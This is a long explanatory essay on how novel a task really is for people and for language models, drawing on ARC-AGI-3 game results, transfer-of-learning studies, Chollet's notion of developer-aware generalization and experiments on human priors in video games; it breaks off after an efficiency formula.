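# How novel is a novel task for humans and for language models

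## Novelty, transfer and prior knowledge

Transfer of learning is the effect of earlier learning on performance, or on further learning, in a different task. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly in pupils and students. It also matters to artificial intelligence researchers whenever they ask whether a system can handle a task it has never seen, because the answer depends on what the system has already seen.

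The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a collection of 135 small video games, also called ARC-AGI-3, as a test for AI systems. In one of them, ls20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of permitted actions, but isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 13 members of the public each tried ls20 once at a testing centre in San Francisco, and six of them finished all seven levels. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 also played ls20 without instructions and scored 0%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the model mistook ls20, which is based on "key combinations", for Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bats a ball against a wall of bricks.

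The people at the testing centre had never played ls20, and GPT-5.5 played as if it had not either. But each came to the game with different prior experience, and how new a task is depends on what the player has done before. The same game can be new to one player and half familiar to another. For example, someone who once owned Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, may see at once how a similar game works, while another player has to work it out.

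Both people and language models commonly compare new games with older ones. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares what 64 people said as they thought aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the published reasoning of language models on the same games. People likened the game to something outside it in 37 of 144 completed runs (25.7%), and models did so in 26 of 119 (21.8%). One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from Super Mario, tried it and dropped the idea. One model related a game to peg solitaire, and another interpreted a game in terms of Lights Out. The count covers only successful runs and analogies that were spoken or written down, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a bad analogy makes a run fail.

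The question matters because claims about whether AI generalizes, meaning that it copes with cases unlike those it learned from, usually rest on tests that their makers call novel. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the ARC-AGI-3 games as "never-before-seen". In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked how such a capable model could solve fewer than one in ten games "that you and I could beat with reasonable ease". The best score rose from under 1% in March to 99.9% by September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported "meaningful progress towards generalization". Both interpretations assume that the games are new to the model, and the first also assumes that they are about as new to people. The games may draw on things that people know from childhood, in which case a low score partly measures the model's lack of that knowledge. A model may also have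 practised on many games of the same kind, which would account for part of a high score.

### Kinds of transfer

Earlier learning can make a new task easier (positive transfer) or harder (negative transfer). *Teaching Transfer* (Perkins and Salomon, 1988) illustrates positive transfer with a person who can drive a car and rents a small truck to move house. The person has never driven a truck, but finds the drive "unfamiliar, yet familiar". An example of negative transfer, from *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992), is people who learn a second language and carry over the sounds and word order of their first.

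They add that negative transfer typically causes trouble only in the early stages, since learners correct for it with experience. This makes it a minor worry for a school, which has years to teach. But a test of a player's first few minutes with a game covers only the early stage, when a wrong idea such as GPT-5.5's Breakout theory can decide the result.

Near transfer is the use of existing knowledge or skill on a similar task, as when a garage mechanic repairs the engine of a new car model with much the same design as earlier ones. Far transfer is its use on a task that differs in content or context, as when a chess player applies the maxim "take control of the center" to politics. Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far are intuitive notions with no strict measure.

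Two tasks can also look alike to the person who sets them but different to the person who has to do them. Goldstone and Day (2017), in *Transfer of Knowledge*, retell a story about physics students who had learned to calculate how long a ball takes to fall from a tower. In the exam, the ball fell down a well. The students did very poorly and complained that the course had included no "well problems". To a physicist, the two problems are the same calculation with a different height. The story is an anecdote, not an experiment, but it shows why anyone who calls two tasks close should say for whom.

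### Priors and first contact

A prior is an expectation, innate or learned, that a learner holds before meeting a task. In TU93, another ARC-AGI-3 game, one player whom Liu and colleagues recorded had guessed before the fourteenth move that a green spot was the goal, although nothing in the game had yet confirmed it. The player reached the spot only on the twenty-third move.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, describe how priors speed up learning. Their account has layers. At the bottom is the learner's picture of this particular game, and above it sits more general knowledge, such as how objects fall or how platform games tend to work, which makes some pictures of the game more plausible than others from the start. A person who has mastered one platform game therefore learns the next one faster. In symbols,

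P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) × P(Ω)

where Ω is a candidate account of how the game works and e is what the player has observed so far. The prior P(Ω) is the player's belief in that account before any observation, and P(e | Ω) is the probability of the observations if the account were true.

An invented example shows how prior knowledge can both help and hurt. Suppose that a player is considering only two accounts of a game, "this is Breakout" and "this is about matching keys", and that every move produces evidence four times as likely under the second. A player who starts at even odds gives the second account 80% after one move. A player who starts out 99% sure of Breakout still favours it after three moves and switches only at the fourth. A player who started out equally sure of the keys account would have favoured it from the beginning and looked talented.

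Experimenters can show how much prior knowledge helps by taking it away. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer resembled anything familiar. People needed twice as long with the redrawn version, while a program that learned from scratch by trial and error needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

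First-contact performance is how well a learner does on a task never encountered before, such as using a foreign ticket machine for the first time. ARC-AGI-3 measures it by allowing each person one attempt at each game. Novelty is hard to preserve because it wears off with use; Ying and colleagues call it "ephemeral". It can wear off even within one session. People in the ARC-AGI-3 study got through about nine games in 90 minutes. The ninth game had new rules, but by then the grid, the controls and the absence of instructions were familiar.

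### How a language model acquires its history

Most of a language model's history comes from pretraining. Developers feed a neural network text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a modern model is trained on tens of trillions of tokens. It also says that children arrive with expectations about what a language can be, whereas the network starts with none and must extract them from the text.

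The same paper describes a network trained only on artificial sequences, each in a newly invented "language". After this training, it could pick up natural language from the passage it was given. Ordinary prose was therefore a new task for this network, whereas it is not new to any commercial chatbot.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, and a program checks the result. Training then changes the weights to make whatever led to a correct result more likely. This can make a whole type of test familiar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model generates more tasks of that type and solves them, a reliable checker verifies the solutions, and the developers train on the reasoning behind them. The loop can reach millions of tasks.

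The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with two earlier ARC tests, which used coloured grid puzzles. It cites the fact that Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on such a puzzle. ARC uses those numbers as codes for the two colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data, but weaker evidence that it had been trained on large numbers of generated puzzles.

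A model can also learn from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. During a game, the window may hold the instructions, the moves so far and the model's own notes. The weights don't change, and the model loses whatever drops out of the window. When a model with fixed weights plays the game ls20, it learns about the game only through its context window.

*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) explains learning from a few examples as a recombination of features that the model already represents. It remains open whether a model can form a truly novel concept from so few examples, and the paper leaves the same question open for people.

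### Harnesses and human baselines

A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that carried forward the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% on the same games in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions.

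A harness can also give a model someone else's experience, as when a programmer who has played the games writes a good strategy into the harness. In his remarks in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are open to every customer.

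The human baseline is the human score that serves as the yardstick for an AI system. There is no standard way to set it. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual tasks, uses three tests with three different yardsticks:

- ARC-AGI-3 takes the number of moves that the middle player needed for a level (with an even number of players, the higher of the two middle values). It counts first-time players who completed the level, so those who got stuck drop out.
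- AI GameStore, another set of games, takes the median score among the participants who played each game, from a pool of 106 people whom the researchers recruited online.
- BabyVision, a set of visual questions that includes mazes and tangled lines, takes the accuracy of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

"Human level" therefore means something else on each of them, before anyone has asked how familiar the task was to the humans.

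### Four cases

Since people and language models have different histories, a task can fall into any of four cases.

| | Familiar to people | New to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to language models** | Writing a thank-you note | Reading a letter in Finnish without ever having learned Finnish |
| **New to language models** | Following one cable by eye through the tangle behind a desk | Playing a card game that a family made up last night |

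The thank-you note tests a skill that both people and models have practised, so it is of little use for studying novelty. The model has an enormous head start on the Finnish letter, and nobody would conclude from the result that people cannot generalize. People have the advantage with the cable because they have followed things with their eyes since infancy. They rarely write down how they do it, so a model that learned mainly from text has had little chance to pick it up. If the model fails with the cable, the conclusion that it cannot learn is no better founded than the one about people and the letter.

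Most people who design novelty tests want a task like the family card game. But even that game uses cards, turns and suits, which both humans and language models know. Familiarity comes in degrees, which a table with four cells cannot show.

A test maker who relies on a human sense of what is new may also misjudge what is new to a model. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) gives a rough idea of the gap, though for pieces of text rather than tasks. The researchers scored answers from two small models by their distance in meaning from the pretraining text, and asked a person which answer in each of 149 pairs was more novel or creative. The person's choice matched the score on 83% of the pairs. The comparison used only one person and one set of questions.

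Changing a task's format may be enough to shift it from one case towards another. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. People had needed fewer moves than AI systems in the original games, but that advantage did not reappear in the text versions. The rewriting removed pictures that people read at a glance and put the games in the medium most familiar to language models, and either change could explain the result. So could differences between the puzzles, since some of the originals are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text.

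## What counts as a new task

Researchers call a task new in at least three senses, and a game that is new in one sense may be old in another. Ying and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-3 game that is simple enough to check against each sense. The player, who gets no instructions, can slide tiles sideways and wins by lining up the cells that match the colour of a single cell set apart at the bottom of the screen.

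### New levels and new rules

In the weakest sense, a task is new if the player has not met this instance of it. Suppose someone has finished a level of the tile game in which the lone cell was yellow. In the next level the cell is blue, and the tiles start in other places. A player who had only memorized the moves would now fail, so the second level tests something, but not much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls this kind of success local generalization, meaning that a system handles new cases from a familiar range after seeing many examples from that range. He puts the game CoinRun in this category. Researchers use it to test AI systems on levels the systems have not played, but a program generates those levels, and developers who have the program can produce as much practice material as they like.

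A very simple machine can pass such a test. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with a suitable action for each. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored arrangements of the tile game, every new level would closely resemble a stored one, and the table would win without containing anything like the rule about colours. It would be useless once the tiles could also move up and down.

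Ying and colleagues therefore reserve the term "novel game" for games whose rules, object properties or goals are unknown to the player at first, or change during play. New starting positions or colours are not enough. The player has to build a new world model, an internal picture of what the objects are, how they behave and what causes what. By this definition, the tile game is new when a person first plays it, but its second level is not. If the tiles began to move up and down in level five, that level would be new because the player would have to revise the model.

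Their layered account of learning also shows which parts of a player's knowledge a new game leaves intact. Written out layer by layer, the earlier formula becomes:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × … × P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)

Here Ω₁ is the model of this particular game, such as "tiles slide sideways and matching colours must line up", and Ω₂ and the rest are the more general layers. A mental map of New York, the paper's own example, belongs to Ω₁ and is not useful in another city, while an understanding of everyday physics applies in both.

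A hypothetical example shows how many moves the upper layers can save. Suppose a player can imagine 64 possible goals for the tile game, and each well-chosen move rules out half of those remaining. Finding the goal then takes six moves. A player who has met many puzzles may suspect that a cell set apart from the others is a hint. If that leaves only four goals worth considering, finding the right one takes two moves.

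When this player first encounters the game, Ω₁ is new but the abstract layers carry over. At the next level, Ω₁ carries over too, and only the observations are new. If the lone cell were only decoration, or if tiles vanished at random, the player would have reason to doubt the abstract layers as well. People can apparently manage even that to some extent, since Ying and colleagues cite evidence that people learn to act in environments that violate basic physical properties.

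The definition leaves open how much of the model a player must rebuild before a game counts as novel. The researchers ask for games very different from chess, Go and the classic Atari titles, so that an AI system can't reuse an existing model or a published walkthrough. But they also recommend making novel games by altering existing ones, and they mention a set of 120 variants of grid games such as tic-tac-toe and Gomoku. An experienced Gomoku player, used to trying to get five stones in a row, would have to revise very little of their model to play a version that requires six.

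### New to the system and to its makers

Suppose a programmer spends an evening with the tile game, then writes a program that reads the colour of the lone cell and slides the matching cells into line. The program wins the first time it runs. Chollet would credit it with system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system itself has not encountered, but not with developer-aware generalization, which requires that the developer has not encountered them either. The second measure is the first applied to the system and its developer together.

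Chollet counts the designers' knowledge because otherwise a machine can get credit for work that a person did. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out how to solve them and written the method into the program, so the score reflected his intelligence. Testers can usually ignore this problem with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess also helps with learning other things. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but according to Chollet neither the machine nor the knowledge gained in building it was useful for anything except similar board games.

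Training data can substitute for hand-written rules. A developer who trains a network on millions of generated tile puzzles has prepared it for the tile game about as thoroughly as the programmer who wrote down the solution. Chollet concludes that a test that measures only skill can be beaten with either unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, and that neither needs to make the system better at anything else.

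He applies the idea to people too, with evolution in the developer's place. People today deal with situations that none of their ancestors faced while the human brain was evolving, so their abilities go beyond what evolution prepared them for. A closer everyday parallel might be a player who has never played the tile game but has had a friend explain it. That player's result would not count as a score from a first encounter with the game.

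*ARC-AGI-3* bases its official leaderboard on this distinction. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared for the games, whether by using the public games or by training on many similar games. One of its trials shows why. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, including ls20, and then ran the harnesses on public games that the researchers had not had access to. In a variant of TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of the researchers' harnesses. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

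The foundation takes this as evidence that the builders' knowledge does not carry over to games they haven't seen. The BP35 result fits that view. But TR87 was also not one of the three games, and a strategy devised for other games seems to have carried over to it very well. The people who wrote the harness deserve some of the credit for that transfer.

Developer-aware generalization is harder to judge for a language model than for ANALOGY. No developer has read all of the training text, and the people who wrote it did not think of themselves as the model's designers. If one of them posted a solution to the tile game on a forum, the company that trained the model may believe the game is new to it. By Chollet's reasoning, the game is not new, because the solution came from outside the model.

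### Why a learnable task cannot be entirely new

Nobody could quickly learn a game unrelated to anything the player or the player's makers had met before, though a strict tester might want one. The reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that Chollet states for optimization algorithms. All such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm can beat chance on some problems only by being suited to them, and it does worse than chance on others.

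A lamp that turns red or green each time a player presses a button illustrates the argument. Suppose the first three presses give red. Four presses can produce 16 sequences, and two of these begin with three reds, one ending in red and the other in green. If all 16 are equally likely, the fourth press is as likely to give green as red. The first three presses therefore don't help the player predict the fourth unless the player assumes in advance that lamps tend to behave regularly. A player of the tile game makes the same kind of assumption when they see a tile move and expect it to move again.

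The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including countless patternless ones. Chollet points out that problems in our universe are not distributed that way, so the theorem does not limit how broad a learner can be in practice. It does mean that fast learning always depends on assumptions that happen to fit the task.

Human assumptions help with some tasks more than others. Chollet cites experiments in which people had to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. When there were few points, they quickly found a nearly optimal route. When asked for the longest trip instead, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Both tasks are equally easy to explain, but people have practice at taking short routes, and their brains have machinery for navigation. People are also very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions,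 but they are worse at it in three and cannot do it in four.

Ying and colleagues accept this limit. They require novel games to be "intuitive and learnable for average human players", and they expect intuitive games to match people's existing expectations. They want to measure human-like adaptation, and they need games that people can play for comparison. In terms of their layers, a novel game therefore has a new Ω₁ and, for people, mostly old layers above it. The requirement does not ensure that those layers are equally old for an AI system.

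### Similar in what respect?

If every learnable task is partly familiar, then a task's novelty depends on how much it resembles what the learner has met before. But resemblance is hard to define. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a 1972 essay, argues that any two things are alike in some respect, and that counting the properties they share does not help.

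The argument rests on counting shared properties, where belonging to any possible group of things counts as a property. With three things, any two share exactly two properties, membership of the pair and membership of the trio. With n things, any two share 2^(n−2) properties. With ten games, every pair shares 256, so the tile game would have as much in common with chess as with a copy of itself in other colours.

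Most of these groups are silly. Counting only the properties that matter would exclude them, but Goodman argues that which properties matter depends on who is comparing and why. He imagines three glasses, two with a colourless liquid and one with a bright red liquid. The colourless ones look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group it with the plain water. The lookup table for the tile game has the same problem, since someone must first decide what makes one arrangement of tiles "near" another.

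He adds that once we say how two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". Someone who calls two games similar in that both require lining things up has said only that both require it. The old rule that learning transfers to similar tasks therefore means almost nothing until someone specifies which similarities count.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take the criticism seriously but think that psychology can answer it. Comparing things makes some respects stand out, and experimenters can predict which. In one study they discuss, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Including Poland had drawn attention to political systems (the study dates from the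 Cold War), while including Norway drew attention to geography.

What a person knows also changes which features are relevant. Novices sort physics problems by surface features, such as the objects involved, while experts sort them by the principle needed to solve them. People also compare things partly by matching the roles of their parts, so an atom can resemble the solar system even though nothing in it is hot or yellow like the sun. A player who thinks of a slot machine when seeing the tile game may notice matching symbols in a row, while one who thinks of a sliding-block puzzle may notice which way each tile can move.

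This keeps similarity viable as a subject for research, but makes it harder to certify a task as new, because the answer now depends on the learner, the setting and even the other tasks in view. It may also depend on the direction of comparison, since people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. *Transfer asymmetry* (Yamaguchi, 2025) still describes how the similarity of two learning contexts is determined as unresolved. Its two experiments suggest that features unique to one context matter as well as shared features, which implies that a list of what two games have in common would not be enough to tell how similar they are.

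### The learner's own view

Day and Goldstone (2011), in *Analogical Transfer From a Simulated Physical System*, propose that transfer depends on how similar two tasks are in the learner's mind. They gave 63 students two computer tasks that looked nothing alike. In the first, a ball swung between two elastic bands, and the student could switch on a fan that blew from the left. Some students had to drive the ball to the pin on the far right, and others had to bring it to rest in the middle. Students could widen the swing to reach the pin by running the fan only while the ball moved right, or damp the swing to stop the ball by running the fan only while it moved left.

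The experimenters presented the second task as unrelated. It showed figures for the population of a city, which became more attractive when it had fewer than 500,000 residents and less attractive when it had more. The student could advertise to make it more attractive, and had to bring the population either to a million or to a steady 500,000. Both tasks ran on the same equation:

new velocity = old velocity + (midpoint − position) × constant + push

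In the city, the population takes the place of the ball's position, and advertising takes the place of the fan.

Students with matching goals, such as widening the swing and then reaching a million, needed 681 steps on average for the city task. Those with mismatched goals needed 1,104. Within the hour, 75% of the first group and 48% of the second finished. (The averages include unfinished attempts, which the experimenters entered as 2,000 steps.)

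A further experiment with 91 students added a control group that had practised on an unrelated spacecraft task. The matched group needed 484 steps, the mismatched group 957 and the control group 1,020. The mismatched students showed no measurable benefit from having just spent about ten minutes with the same underlying system. Judged by its rules alone, the city task was equally familiar to both groups that had worked with the ball, so the matched group's advantage apparently came from carrying over a way of acting towards a goal.

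A small change in appearance also mattered. When the fan stood on the right and blew left, matching goals no longer gave a reliable advantage (840 steps against 993). Day and Goldstone explain that people associate rightward movement with "more", so only a push to the right fits advertising. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the main effect, because a gap of 153 steps remained and an experiment with 56 students could easily have missed a small benefit.

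The order of the tasks also mattered, even though they were equally similar on paper in either order. Students who did the city task before the ball task gained nothing from matching goals, even among those who had finished the city task.

In the 91-student experiment, only 17 of the 58 students who had worked with the ball reported seeing any relevant similarity. The advantage of matching goals was about as large among those who reported none, though neither group was big enough to give a reliable result on its own. In a separate experiment, students who had to memorize which parts of the two tasks corresponded lost the advantage. Players' reports may therefore be a poor guide to what they are drawing on, and counts of spoken analogies, like those from the think-aloud study of the ARC-AGI-3 games, can miss what they use.

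Day and Goldstone inferred what their students were thinking from the pattern of results. Menendez (2026), in *From expert to learner metrics of transfer*, measured perceived similarity directly, in two studies with 483 undergraduates. The students watched a short lesson about ladybug metamorphosis. They then saw pairs of animal pictures and judged, for example, whether the animal on the left could look like the one on the right when it grew up. They took the test again about a month later.

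The students also arranged pictures of animals on a screen, putting similar ones close together. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* measures similarity by the distances between the pictures. The students' groups only partly matched those of biologists. For instance, they put snakes with worms, and shrimp with other sea animals instead of with insects and their relatives. In both studies, the closer a student had placed an animal to the ladybug, the more likely that student was to extend the lesson to it.

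In the first study, the students sorted the animals before the lesson, so the lesson cannot have produced their similarity judgments. But the result is still a correlation, and students who already knew some biology might both sort the animals better and learn more. The studies also varied the pictures in the lesson. Detailed diagrams led students to apply the idea to animals like the ladybug, while plain diagrams led them to apply it to animals unlike the ladybug, and this difference was still present a month later.

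### How novelty runs out

Games become less novel as a player plays more of them, even when the rules change. A player who has learned from a dozen games that a cell that stands out is usually the target will start the next game with four possible goals in mind instead of 64.

Chollet notes that intelligence testers have long assumed that people do not practise for the test. When one group of people has become too familiar with a game, testers can recruit another. With language models, testers are less sure of finding a player who is new to the game. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one session of the tile game to the next, but its developers can play the public games, read about others and study where the last model failed. By the developer-aware standard, a game becomes less new as developers learn about it, even if no model ever trains on it.

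Ying and colleagues propose continually generating new games by changing the mechanics, the goals or the number of players. The objection to CoinRun applies here too. Once developers can run the generator, they can train on its output, and the next game is only another sample from a known range. The proposal works as long as the generator keeps producing different rules and not just different arrangements. The researchers suggest that language models could help invent the rules, while people check that the games are playable. But a language model may well invent games that resemble those in its training data, which are also the games other language models know best.

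The ARC Prize Foundation relies mainly on secrecy. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 110 of the 135 games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the public ones. But to test a commercial model, it has to send the contents of a game to the company that runs the model. It accepts a small risk of leakage for 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

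## What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Keeping a game secret stops people from learning its rules in advance, but they still know a lot when they start. They expect solid ground to hold them up, suspect that a key opens something, and press the left arrow key to go left. Researchers have tried to find out how much this knowledge helps, mostly by building games in which it is no longer useful.

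### One platform game in many disguises

Dubey and colleagues found that players took twice as long over a simple game when it looked unfamiliar. They built a larger game for their main experiments, in which a small figure has to use platforms and ladders to fetch a key and then reach a door. If the figure touches a pink monster, lands on spikes or falls off the bottom, the game restarts. They then masked parts of the game, changing how it looked but keeping the rules and the shortest route to the door.

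Each version of the game had 120 players, recruited online, and nobody could play more than one version. Players had up to 30 minutes. They knew to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but not what they had to do to finish. The table gives the averages. Its last column counts the different game states a player passed through, so a high number means a lot of wandering. An affordance is what a thing lets someone do with it. For example, a platform lets the figure stand on it.

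| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Odd ladders | Ladders look normal, but climbing them takes alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Masked meanings | Objects and ladders are plain blocks of colour | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Masked affordances | Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
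| Reversed meanings | Dangers look like coins and ice cream, the key and door like spikes and enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| No visual similarity | Affordances masked, and every platform and ladder has its own texture | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Hidden objects | Meanings masked, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object priors masked | No meanings, affordances, similarity or visible objects | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

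The researchers turned the whole window on its side in one further version, so that the figure fell sideways, and reversed the arrow keys in another. Players took close to 3 minutes with each.

Players apparently find it easier to guess the goal when they know what the objects are. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Those players also spent a larger share of their time getting from the key to the door, since they had no sign that the two belonged together.

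Similarity helps in a different way, by letting people apply what they learn about one platform to others that look the same. With affordances masked, people climbed slowly towards the door at the top at first, then sped up once they had learned which texture would bear their weight. When every platform had its own texture, they had to learn about each one separately and stayed slow to the end.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations matter most. They rank first the idea that things which stand out are worth visiting, and second the idea that things which look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a ladder is for ranks lower. The completion times support this ranking less well than they seem to, because the versions of the game with hidden objects and without similarity each removed two priors at once. Masking only the meanings of objects added 2.5 minutes to the original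 time, bringing it to 4.3 minutes, and masking only the affordances added 2.9, bringing it to 4.7. Hiding the objects added another 3.4 minutes to the time with masked meanings, and removing similarity added another 2.9 to the time with masked affordances. Measured by these increases, removing each of the four priors slowed players by about the same amount.

Their combined effect is much clearer. With all four masked, people moved about almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. In another version, the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

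### What the control experiment rules out

Some of the redrawn screens are also busier than the original, and clutter alone might slow people down. To check this, Dubey and colleagues returned to their first, smaller game and the program that had learned it from scratch, and masked the same priors there. The game's only reward comes at the very end, so the program also gets a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. If the new pictures were harder for any learner, the program should have slowed down too.

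The program needed about as many moves as before when the researchers masked meanings, objects or affordances, but nearly twice as many when they removed visual similarity. The researchers attribute this exception to the program's convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere on the screen. What the program learns about one ladder therefore carries over to every ladder that looks the same, so it had a similarity prior.

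The control makes it unlikely that the redrawn games were harder to learn from pixels. They may still have been harder on human eyes, since a screen full of decoys could tire a person without affecting a network. This concern is weakest for the version with masked meanings, where people took more than twice as long even though plain blocks are simpler to look at than drawings.

The control also had to use the smaller game because the larger one was too hard for the program. Even on the smaller game, a more standard learning program and a systematic search came nowhere near solving it in 10 million steps. The program's averages cover five successful runs, too few to detect a modest slowdown.

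A program with no prior training is a useful control for visual clutter, but it doesn't represent AI systems in general well. The training data of a model trained on pictures and text includes many keys and ladders, so masking these objects could slow that model down too.

The 20-minute average for the hardest version probably understates how hard the game was for everyone who started it, because it covers only people who stayed and finished within the half hour. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

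### When a prior misleads

The version with reversed meanings took people 1.8 minutes longer than the one with plain blocks, a clear case of negative transfer.

A correct prior can also lower a player's score. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players had guessed the ending correctly, so they saw no reason to look around. Moving at random worked better only because the rewards were in places that nobody would think to visit.

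Adults can even do worse than children in this way. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, describes a machine that starts when someone puts the right blocks on it. Either single blocks start it, or only combinations do. Children and adults both initially thought combinations less likely. Some then saw single blocks start the machine, and others saw that it took a combination. The experimenters then introduced new blocks whose effects fitted either rule. Children and adults did equally well if they had seen single blocks work. If they had seen that it took a combination, the children put the right combinations on the machine and the adults did not. The result also held for low-income families in Peru and children in an American preschool programme.

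Both age groups initially leaned the same way, so the adults went wrong by not moving far enough from their first opinion. They resemble the hypothetical player who started out nearly certain of Breakout.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Before the masking experiments, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how people learn real video games. They recruited 127 people online and gave each person one of four Atari games that was new to them. The players knew only that the arrow keys and the space bar did something. They had to play for at least 15 minutes and earned more money for higher scores.

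For comparison, the researchers used published scores of the double DQN (DDQN), a program that learns Atari games by trial and error from the screen image and the score. They chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people beat the fully trained program, and Amidar and Stargunner, in which it beats people.

People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they had passed the scores the program reached after 46 and 115 hours of play in all four games. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. In every game but Amidar, they reached the level of an expert tester who had trained on each game for two hours. The comparison with the tester favors the newcomers, because the researchers compared each player's best score so far with the tester's average.

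The researchers call the comparison with the early DDQN scores unfair because the program has to learn to see before it can learn to play. So they also compared how fast people and the program improved starting from the same score, at a point when the program could already play to some extent.

The researchers then varied what newcomers to Frostbite knew before they played. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding birds and crabs. Players given no help averaged 356 points in their first round. Those who had watched a stranger's 86-second round averaged 1,144, and those who had read the original manual averaged 1,848. Players without help took about five minutes to reach around 1,000 points.

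Blurring the animals in Frostbite, so that players could not tell a bird from a fish, made no detectable difference (417 points). In the masking results, by contrast, hiding what objects were more than doubled the time players took. The two findings are compatible because the blurring left the water, the ice and the igloo recognizable, so players could still see where it was safe to stand. Knowing about birds also does not help much in Frostbite, because its birds push the player around, which real birds are too light to do. Prior knowledge about an object helps only if the designer made it behave like the real thing, as with the key that opens the door in the platform game.

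The scores also varied so much that a moderate effect of blurring could have gone unnoticed. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 167 to 545 points for the normal game and from 216 to 618 for the blurred one.

### Ninety games made of coloured blocks

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) studied which priors would let a program learn as fast as people do. They started from 27 simple grid games and altered the objects or rules to get 90, each with four to six levels. Every object was a plain block of one colour, and the colours changed from player to player so that red could not come to suggest danger. Each of 300 people played six games, and the researchers dropped a player's results for any game the player remembered playing before.

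In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. A typical person finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. The DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and did not win a third within a million. People generally finished the other games within 1,000 steps too. People can evidently learn quickly without recognizing any of the objects, as long as they can see where the objects are.

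To compare players across games, the researchers used a measure of learning efficiency:

efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

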